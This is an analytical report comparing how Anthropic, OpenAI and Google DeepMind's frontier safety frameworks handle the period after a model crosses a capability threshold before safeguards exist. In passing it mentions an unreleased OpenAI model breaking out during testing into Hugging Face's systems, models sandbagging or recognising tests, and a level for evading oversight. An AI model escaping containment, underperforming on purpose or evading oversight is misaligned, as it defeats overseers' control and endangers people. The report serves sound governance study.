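# When AI capabilities outrun safeguards: the interim provisions of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

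## Capability thresholds, required safeguards and the three frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of advanced AI names the capabilities that would make its models dangerous and the safeguards those capabilities require. Anthropic publishes the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. All three address harm on a very large scale, such as an attack with a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

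### The if-then form

The frameworks grew out of the rule that if a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability the developer has named in advance, the safeguards required for that threshold must be in place. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on the company's legal duties, credits METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, with first proposing policies of this type.

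For example, a model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it can give "novices", people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then meet a set standard for protecting the model from theft. Before releasing the model to outsiders, it must also have safeguards against people using it to create such a threat.

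The safeguards fall into three kinds, because a capable model can do harm by different routes:

- Security controls protect the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer and remove the restrictions built into it. Typical controls are encryption, strict limits on staff access and round-the-clock monitoring for intruders.
- Safeguards against misuse deal with users. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (smaller programs that spot and block such requests), ban offenders and reserve some abilities for customers whose identity they have checked.
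- Safeguards against misalignment deal with the model itself, in case it pursues aims its developer did not intend. They include logging and monitoring what the model does, limiting its permissions and making a human approve its actions.

Misalignment is the main reason the frameworks also cover internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems. A model that writes code inside an AI company may have access to sensitive systems long before customers can use it.

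The if-then form lets a developer put off expensive protections until a model's abilities call for them, and nobody has to agree on when that will be. Its weakness is that the developer can keep the promise only if the protections are ready by the time the model has those abilities.

### Why an interim period can arise

The interim period is the time between a model crossing a capability threshold and the required safeguards being in place. Interim measures are the temporary protections a developer uses during that period. Developers plan ahead to avoid an interim period. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards as soon as a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main thresholds, to give warning before a model crosses them.

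Such planning depends on seeing early enough that a model will cross a threshold, and capabilities can arrive sooner than a developer expects. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that none of its models had reached Critical, the higher of its two levels, and that it expected to update the framework before any did. Sixteen months later, the company said it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI had not published the expected update when its *Path to Astra* confirmed, on 1 September 2026, that Astra had met the threshold.

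In a second case that summer, a different, unreleased OpenAI model broke out during testing and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

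Safeguards take months to build. In an October 2024 note on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described four layers of protection against misuse that its teams were still developing for more capable models: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and more detailed monitoring, and a procedure for responding to newly found jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in February 2026 the company set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for them. The work produced a method for testing only one type of safeguard, and only on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic finished it on 6 October, more than seven months after setting the goal and ahead of its target date of 1 January 2027.

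The developers have not fully worked out which safeguards the highest thresholds require. OpenAI lists security controls and examples of safeguards for its lower level, High, but has no equivalent list for Critical. Google may settle on specific safeguards only when a model reaches the threshold, based on the threats at that time. Anthropic used to list the controls for future levels but stopped because it found this too rigid. An interim period at this level therefore has to cover designing the safeguards as well as building them.

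### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The third threshold covers AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets and enough autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to make serious sabotage plausible. The fourth covers AI that automates research and development in key fields, though for now Anthropic tests for this only in AI research.

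For each capability threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. For the higher weapons threshold, the company plans protections at least as strong as those of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its existing package of classifiers, access controls and security measures, and will apply them to a wider range of uses. For the industry, it recommends safeguards strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or reliably jailbreak it. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale from RAND, a US research institute, that grades security by the attackers it can withstand. The term "required safeguards" has fit Anthropic's policy less closely since 2026, when the company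 rewrote the policy on the ground that the overall risk depends on several developers.

In place of the older requirements, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out the risks of its models and whether it believes the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy, approve each report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Anthropic must brief the trust regularly and needs its approval for some decisions, including those that rest largely on marginal risk, meaning the risk Anthropic's models add to what other developers' models already pose. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists planned improvements, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

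### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate complete cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

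The capability level determines when OpenAI must have safeguards in place. A High model requires security controls during development and sufficient safeguards before deployment. A Critical model requires sufficient safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI doesn't intend to release it. The type of safeguard depends on the area. In biology, a High model requires security controls and protection against misuse. In cybersecurity, it also requires protection against misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale, since a model with hacking skills might get past the company's own monitoring. For a High model in self-improvement, the framework requires only security controls.

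OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body appointed by the company's leadership, reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The leadership decides, and the board can reverse its decision.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Three concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation, which Google still treats as exploratory. Two more concern AI research, one for a model whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress and one for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One of these applies when a model can understand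 its own situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

Google divides its safeguards into security mitigations and deployment mitigations, and the deployment mitigations cover both misuse and misalignment. For security, it uses RAND's scale and recommends an enhanced version of level 2 for the misuse CCLs, level 3 for accelerated AI research and level 4 for fully automated AI research. Deployment mitigations have no such scale. Google builds a set of protections, tests them and assesses the remaining risk. If a model has reached a CCL, the assessment must include a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptably low in the proposed use. An internal governance body, which the framework does not name, then decides whether to accept the safety case.

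The three companies set different thresholds. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so its policy has no direct counterpart to the one that Astra crossed. All three companies have thresholds for automated AI research, but they measure it differently. One of Anthropic's tests is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's Critical level includes a much larger speed-up, sustained for several months, in which an advance worth a full model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google gives no figure.

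### The texts in force in December 2026

All three frameworks are company policies that the companies themselves can change. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and its board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's leadership decides on changes after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group. Google reviews its framework at least once a year and expects it to evolve substantially. Laws in California and the European Union now require similar frameworks, but OpenAI meets those requirements through a separate governance document and keeps the Preparedness Framework as its own approach.

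Anthropic's policy has changed most often. Version 1.0 dates from September 2023. Version 2.0, from October 2024, introduced the terms "Capability Thresholds" and "Required Safeguards" and kept the company's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Two smaller updates followed in 2025. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite, and Anthropic has revised it four times since. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's policy page still listed it as current when last updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

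Two days earlier, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The policy text does not record this pause, but since version 3.1 it has explicitly stated that Anthropic may pause development or deployment even where no commitment obliges it to.

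OpenAI is in a more awkward position because it considers its current framework out of date. Most of the framework goes back to December 2023, and version 2 dates from 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026, as Constantin reported, the company announced a rewrite because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later it still used the existing thresholds to classify Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, describes the company's safeguards during research, internal use and public release, but it is not a new framework. OpenAI appears not to have published the rewrite by early December, so version 2 remains in force.

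Google published the first version of its framework in May 2024, version 2.0 in February 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2025. The current version, 3.1, is dated 17 April 2026.

On the interim period, these texts give the following answers in brief.

| Framework in force | What happens if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards exist |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | Anthropic may go ahead if it judges the risks justified and explains why in a Risk Report; it promises delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. |
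| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | At High, OpenAI may not deploy the model; at Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Development may continue if Google judges security adequate; external release, and high-risk internal use in the case of AI research and misalignment, must wait until Google accepts the remaining risk. |

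## How a developer decides that a threshold has been crossed

The interim period begins when a model gains a dangerous capability, but the interim provisions apply only once the developer finds that it has. All three companies make that finding themselves, mostly from their own tests. If the finding comes late, staff or customers may already be using the model without the required safeguards. A warning issued before the model reaches the threshold gives the developer time to build those safeguards, which may prevent an interim period.

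Much depends on what a company does when its tests are inconclusive, as they often are. Testing directly whether a chatbot helps a novice build a biological weapon would be too dangerous, so developers rely on exam questions, expert judgement and exercises that cover part of the task. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes such tests as "often highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", especially where an attacker would need practical laboratory skills.

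### Anthropic's burden of proof

Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, required Anthropic to show that a model was well below each threshold. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold, by upgrading to its ASL-3 protections and checking whether the model needed the next level, ASL-4.

Before testing a model fully, Anthropic checked whether it was "notably more capable" than the last model it had fully tested. A model met this standard if it had four times the "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. It also met the standard if six months had passed, because better fine-tuning and prompting might have made even an existing model more capable in that time. If neither condition applied, Anthropic did not have to test further,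 though the Responsible Scaling Officer could order it.

In the second stage, Anthropic had to identify the likely ways of causing a catastrophe with the model and produce strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It tested versions without safety training because an attacker might jailbreak or steal the model. It also had to forecast how far the scores might rise before the next round of tests. The company aimed to finish within about a month of the trigger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the evidence was good enough.

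This rule made the official crossing come earlier, because doubt alone was enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic expected that it might spend "a substantial period" protecting models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold. The drawback was that some of these safeguards might turn out to be unnecessary. If a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training until the ASL-3 measures were ready.

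Anthropic added an earlier checkpoint for automated AI research, which tested whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that failed could not have reached the full threshold, so Anthropic did not need to test it against that threshold directly. The company aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model passed.

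Under the policy, Anthropic could still find out late that a model had crossed a threshold. The one-month limit was only a target, and the six-month trigger could lead to that finding when customers were already using the model. The policy set no threshold for cyberattacks and let Anthropic test for that capability before or after deployment.

Since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, formally crossing a threshold no longer obliges the company to have the old required safeguards in place before going ahead.

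### OpenAI's overall judgement

OpenAI tests models before deployment, starting with automated "scalable evaluations". Each has an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive may include laboratory studies, tests by outside organisations or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

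OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment", which includes how far it trusts the tests, and no score is decisive on its own. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, its Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend nothing further. The framework has no general rule that OpenAI must treat a model as High when it cannot rule that level out.

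Some of the testing rules lean towards caution. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what users might get it to do. If a model can deliberately underperform in tests (known as sandbagging), OpenAI must either test it in a way that overcomes this or assume a conservative upper estimate of its abilities.

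Testing a model just before deployment works better for OpenAI's High threshold than for its Critical threshold. If OpenAI discovers at that point that a model is High, it can postpone the launch until the safeguards against misuse are ready. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, so a test just before launch would come too late. OpenAI therefore relies on forecasts for the Critical threshold. If they suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company tests a version of it partway through development.

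OpenAI also uses "extreme caution" with a model that it expects to reach the Critical threshold, and its Safety Advisory Group can order deep dives on models that may be getting close. OpenAI issued its August 2026 warning about Astra at this stage, before it had confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's framework applies to new public models, to internal-only agents that are substantially more capable than earlier systems, and to existing models when a change such as releasing the weights makes the earlier assessment out of date. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

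### Google's early-warning evaluations

Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. The assessment centres on early-warning evaluations, which estimate how close the model is to a CCL. Each CCL has an alert threshold, which is meant to signal that a model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment.

A model that sets off an alert has not necessarily reached the CCL. Google must then assess how close the model is to the CCL and draw up a response plan, which is usually to apply the safeguards for that CCL early. If Google concludes that the CCL is still distant and the risk acceptable, it may reset the alert threshold instead.

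This design can remove the interim period if the gap between alert and CCL gives Google enough time to prepare the safeguards. Google can test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress speeds up. It repeats the full assessment for a new version of a model only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine Google's earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It runs lighter checks for this after rounds of post-training, the stage that refines a model's behaviour.

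Google DeepMind wrote in its Gemini 3 Pro report that if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model accordingly and applies matching safeguards. This is close to Anthropic's old rule. Google DeepMind did not include it in version 3.1 of its framework, published five months later, so the practice rests on a statement in a report about one model.

### The Tracked Capability Levels

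The Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) of April 2026 are meant to find and assess "less extreme risks sooner" (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post Google updated for the change). So far there is one level for evading oversight, which Google calls stealth and situational awareness, and one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches the CBRN level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm.

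An alert warns that a model is approaching a CCL, whereas a TCL requires Google to build safeguards in proportion to the risk, assess the remaining risk and have its governance body accept that risk before external release. Google has to write a safety case only at a CCL. For the stealth level, it repeats the assessment periodically and includes high-risk internal uses. If the remaining risk from internal use is too high, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

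A company that has already been through this process will have less left to do when a model reaches the corresponding CCL, but the benefit depends on being able to tell the two levels apart. The definitions of the CBRN levels differ mainly in the words "significant" and "severe", and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a paper by a team member at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticises the framework for not explaining the difference in practice. The paper finds the stealth level vague because the framework does not specify which tests would show that a model had reached it. The paper also notes that the framework does not identify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Disagreement about the CBRN level would matter because the level determines whether Google has to produce a safety case.

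### Thresholds that show only in hindsight

Some thresholds for automated AI research are defined by how much a model has already sped up progress, so they are reached late. By the time a model reaches Google's acceleration CCL, the company has been using it for its own research for some time. Google can use data on its own rate of progress as well as tests, which gives it better evidence, but only of a speed-up that has already happened.

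OpenAI sets two indicators for Critical in self-improvement, either of which is enough. One is the sustained fivefold speed-up, which it calls a lagging indicator, and the other is a leading indicator, an AI agent that does research at a superhuman level. OpenAI could in principle recognise such an agent before the speed-up happened. If it relied on the lagging indicator alone, the interim period could run for months before OpenAI declared that the threshold had been crossed, and its rule to halt development at Critical would not take effect until then.

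### The precautionary cases of 2025

In 2025 each of the three companies applied safeguards to a model without having established that the model had reached the company's threshold for biological or similar weapons.

Anthropic was the first to activate safeguards, applying its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May as a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted by Ho and Berg in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Anthropic said the model's knowledge of dangerous weapons had improved so much that the company could no longer clearly rule out the risk. It had little choice under the burden of proof in its own policy.

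The evidence in Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025) came from tests including virology tasks, attempts to get round the screening of DNA orders, and red-teaming, in which experts probed the model for dangerous help. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of these tests, a controlled trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

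Such a trial measures how much the model adds to what people can already find, which exam questions cannot do. It is still a small test of written plans, and someone with a good plan would still be far from having a working weapon. Of the seven developers that the institute compared in July 2025, only Anthropic had run such a trial.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections in place and did not need the policy's provision for interim measures. The policy also required a follow-up check for ASL-4, and the tests included expert red-teaming at that level.

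OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer by itself. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. In the system card, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its test for High. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and was running classifiers and a second, reasoning monitor to catch what got through. Because these High safeguards were in place at launch, it used no interim arrangement either. The precautionary classification was stricter than the text of the framework, which leaves cases of doubt to the Safety Advisory Group's judgement.

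Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning model, on 1 August 2025, before deciding whether it had reached the CBRN critical capability level (CCL). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to reach the alert threshold, but that Google needed to study it further before ruling on the CCL. The model gave more detailed answers than its predecessors, some of them potentially usable in practice, but it also had gaps in its knowledge.

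On release day, Google had safeguards ready, including measures to stop dangerous answers, monitoring for misuse and action against abusive accounts. It had tested them against jailbreaks and concluded in an internal safety case that they addressed the risks. Its security also already met the level that the framework then recommended for this CCL. Google therefore needed no interim provision, whether or not it decided that the model had reached the CCL.

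In November, Google DeepMind reported that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the CCL. By then, customers had been using the model for more than three months while its status was undecided. The safeguards made that tolerable. Without them, if the analysis had found that the model had reached the CCL, those months would have been an undeclared interim period.

### Google's alerts from 2025 to 2026

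Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Google model to reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google responded with safeguards and more frequent testing, and judged that the model had not reached the critical capability level (CCL). An alert alone does not trigger any interim provision.

People outside Google learned of Gemini 2.5 Pro's test results late. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that the model had been in public use since late March 2025 but on 9 April still had no model card, Google's summary of a model's tests and limitations. Google told the magazine that it had tested the model before release. That August, British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" in a letter covered by Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They also complained that the first card contained no substantive detail about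 external testing. Google replied that the model had been through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, also reached the cyber alert threshold. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's main cyber benchmark, up from Deep Think's 4 less than four months earlier, so the margin on any one benchmark can disappear quickly. Google had by then added a harder set of 13 challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, and Google concluded that the model had still not reached the CCL.

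Deep Think set off Google's alert for CBRN weapons in August, but Gemini 3 Pro later did not, although it scored higher on one of the biology benchmarks and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. Google had changed the threshold in between. The old definition referred to significant help with scientific protocols that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one is based on how much additional harm at a severe scale the model can be expected to cause in set scenarios.

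Google argues that this measures real-world danger better than looking at capability alone. Tests on Gemini 3 Pro give that some support. Outside experts found that the model could save trained users time but gave less trained users little help, and sometimes hindered them. Even so, the developer can stop a warning by changing what triggers it, and outsiders can't easily judge whether such a change corrects the standard or loosens it. Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

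Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) also reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not the Critical Capability Level (CCL), according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, which summarises the model card. Successive leading models have now triggered the alert over almost a year, so it gives little further warning. Whether Google decides that a model has reached the CCL now depends on how it interprets the results of its harder tests.

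In July 2026 Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in an interview about biological risks that Google would not launch a model that was reaching a critical capability level (CCL) without appropriate safeguards. She added that no model had yet reached that point (Axios, *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026).

Google gave Gemini 4 Argon first to cybersecurity defenders, on 30 September 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published two weeks later, assesses the model against both the CCLs and the new TCLs. For CBRN weapons, the company also checked whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed. It found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although some parts of the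 process are becoming automated with humans still involved. That would put Argon below the acceleration CCL.

Gemini 4 Carbon followed at the end of October, again for cyber defenders first (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list that runs to 5 November, has no entry for it.

Restricted releases are the main exception to Google's rule of testing before release. The company may skip the full assessment for a "low-risk" external deployment, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if its governance body finds that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a critical capability level. Axios reported that Google puts access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners in this category. The exception lets defenders start work early, but people outside Google can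 then use a model before the company has determined which thresholds the model has crossed.

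## What may stand in for missing safeguards

During an interim period, a developer can either stop or rely on interim measures. Stopping is the more familiar promise, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt deployment and to halt development among the features such policies share. Interim measures let a developer continue, so the standard they must meet matters. Anthropic dropped its explicit test for these measures in February 2026, and the current frameworks of OpenAI and Google have none.

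### Anthropic's interim-risk clause

Anthropic's first policy promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and supported that promise by keeping a margin below the thresholds. According to the change log attached to later versions, the first policy used a sixfold buffer in testing, a three-month testing cycle and lists of specific safeguards. Version 2.0, of October 2024, replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts because Anthropic thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Anthropic also lengthened the testing cycle to six months and began to define its ASL-3 safeguards by the result they had to achieve, with fewer prescribed controls.

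With no fixed margin, more depended on what Anthropic would do if a model's capabilities exceeded its safeguards. Section 6.2 of version 2.2 set out that response. Its wording dates from version 2.0 at the earliest, because it uses the term "Required Safeguards", which that version introduced. The change log records no amendment to it in 2025.

The clause applied if Anthropic determined that a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards but could not put them in place immediately. Anthropic would then "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the safeguards were ready.

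Anthropic would first look for an interim measure that was faster or simpler to implement. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve one if it gave "the same level of assurance as the relevant ASL-3 Standard". For deployment, Anthropic's examples were blocking the model's responses, switching to a less capable model in a particular subject area, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. For security, the example was storing the model weights in an isolated, single-purpose network that met the ASL-3 standard. If several measures gave the required assurance, Anthropic would choose the one that changed customers' experience least.

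If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw a deployed model, replace it with one below the threshold, and bring the original back only after meeting the ASL-3 deployment standard. If the problem was security, it would delete the model weights. The company also promised to pause the training of equally or more capable models until its security met the standard.

Anthropic expected to need the stronger restrictions only rarely. Deleting the weights would destroy the product of a very expensive training run, so the company had good reason to have a substitute for the missing safeguards ready in time, but its executives also had good reason to accept one of doubtful adequacy.

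### The equal-assurance test

If a substitute has to be as good as the safeguard it replaces, the safeguard may not be missing at all. It is not missing in the security example, because the isolated network already met the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic would have been applying the required protection to one small network before extending it to the rest of the company. Until then, it probably could not have used the model normally, since staff and products need systems that can reach the weights.

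For deployment, the test makes most sense as allowing a developer to trade precision for speed. The ASL-3 deployment standard required, among other things, that realistic attackers be highly unlikely to get consistent help towards a catastrophe. A developer can get close to that result quickly by refusing too many requests. A chatbot that answers no questions about virology does not need a classifier that can tell a student's question from a terrorist's. Legitimate users go without those answers until the more precise safeguard is ready, but the level of protection need not fall.

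Anthropic wrote that interim measures "might include" the steps it gave as examples. Each would still have had to meet the test, and some would not have done so easily. Blocking responses or switching models works only if the system can identify the subject of a request, which an attacker may disguise. More sensitive monitoring produces more alarms, but it prevents harm only if someone acts on them in time.

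The word "assurance" is also hard to apply to interim measures. The ASL-3 deployment standard had seven criteria, including several layers of defence, expert red-teaming, rapid repair of jailbreaks and a plan for monitoring whether the protections still worked. The security standard called for audits with independent checks, and Anthropic expected meeting it to take roughly 5–10% of its employees. Anthropic had to document all this in a Safeguards Report, but section 6.2 required no such report for an interim measure. If "assurance" means confidence based on evidence, a new and little-tested measure could hardly provide as much of it, and gathering the same evidence would have used up most of the time the measure was supposed to save.

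Anthropic had deliberately left open how many hours of red-teaming the ASL-3 standard needed and what counted as a pass, saying that this depended on the quality of its other defences. Two executives would therefore have been comparing a hurried measure with a standard that itself required judgement.

The clause also left unclear what would happen if an interim measure was weaker than ASL-3 but arguably adequate. Interim measures had to match ASL-3, but the stronger restrictions applied only if Anthropic could not "adequately mitigate risk". For unintended ambiguities of this kind, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and try to clarify the wording in the next version.

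The clause's narrow scope was probably a greater weakness, because it covered only missing ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4, which it had not yet defined, for the higher weapons threshold. It promised only to describe the ASL-4 safeguards before training or deploying a model that needed them. One of the thresholds for automated AI research required an "affirmative case", a written argument that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. An interim measure could not substitute for this argument, because the equal-assurance test referred only to the ASL-3 standards.

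The clause was written for a case in which Anthropic lacked ASL-3 safeguards, but Anthropic had these in place once it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. The next safeguards it was likely to lack were those for ASL-4, and the clause provided no substitute for them.

### What remains in Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 no longer has the interim-risk clause, the equal-assurance test, or the promises to withdraw a model or delete its weights if no substitute sufficed. Anthropic lists no such removal among the changes in versions 3.1 to 3.4, so the February 2026 rewrite must have removed the clause. The older policy also committed Anthropic to run exercises for emergencies such as a pause in training or a severe jailbreak, but version 3.4 does not mention these exercises.

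That leaves Anthropic's own plans, paired with its more demanding recommendations for the industry. The company expects to meet those recommendations more fully at some thresholds than at others.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, but without a guarantee |
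| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection and response | A similar argument that also covers well-resourced attackers | It states no expectation |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Yes, but without a guarantee |
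| Automated research | Security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment assessments, better red-teaming and externally reviewed Risk Reports | Strong arguments covering outside attackers, malicious insiders and the models themselves | It expects broadly to lead the industry, but does not guarantee safety |

Under the old policy, a shortfall was supposed to be temporary, and Anthropic had to compensate for it in the meantime. Under the current policy, a shortfall against the industry recommendations can last indefinitely, and the policy specifies no required substitute for the missing safeguards. For misaligned AI, Anthropic's plan consists mainly of reporting.

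Anthropic keeps part of the equal-assurance test for known chemical and biological weapons. It may change its specific protections against these weapons, but it promises to maintain "equally or more robust measures over time".

Apart from this, Anthropic must now use its Risk Reports to explain any shortfall. Besides weighing risks against benefits there, it must discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, say whether it thinks it meets the corresponding recommendations. The old clause set a vague ceiling on interim risk, but weighing risks against benefits sets none, because a larger benefit can justify a larger risk. However, Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms.

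Anthropic's closest thing to an interim provision is a rule on departures from safeguards it has already described. If a Risk Report describes a safeguard that is in place or will be introduced shortly, Anthropic must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later Risk Report. That later report must also discuss how the deviations, including temporary ones, affected overall risk.

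The "or" in this rule makes reporting an alternative to keeping the safeguard. Anthropic adds that it should make "a strong attempt" to prevent changes from significantly increasing the risk, but only for "ongoing (as opposed to temporary) changes". On a plain reading, the policy allows a temporary deviation to increase the risk significantly as long as the company tracks and reports it. It does not define "temporary" or "noteworthy". Since Risk Reports appear every three to six months, a short lapse could end long before the public hears of it.

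Suppose Anthropic has described classifiers that guard a model in all its products, and a fault forces the company to switch them off in one product for two weeks. Under version 2.2, it would have had to find an equally strong measure, such as blocking all answers on the dangerous subjects, or withdraw the model from that product. Under version 3.4, it has to track the lapse and report it if it is noteworthy. The promise of equally robust measures for known weapons leaves room for a two-week gap because it includes the words "over time".

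Although the new rule gives Anthropic more freedom to let a safeguard lapse, it has two advantages over the old one. It covers every safeguard that a Risk Report describes, whichever threshold the safeguard belongs to, and it leads to a public account, so outsiders can learn more about a lapse. Under section 6.2, Anthropic had to share its interim plan with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust but did not have to publish it.

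### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI requires temporary safeguards, like permanent ones, to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it does not define how small the remaining risk must be.

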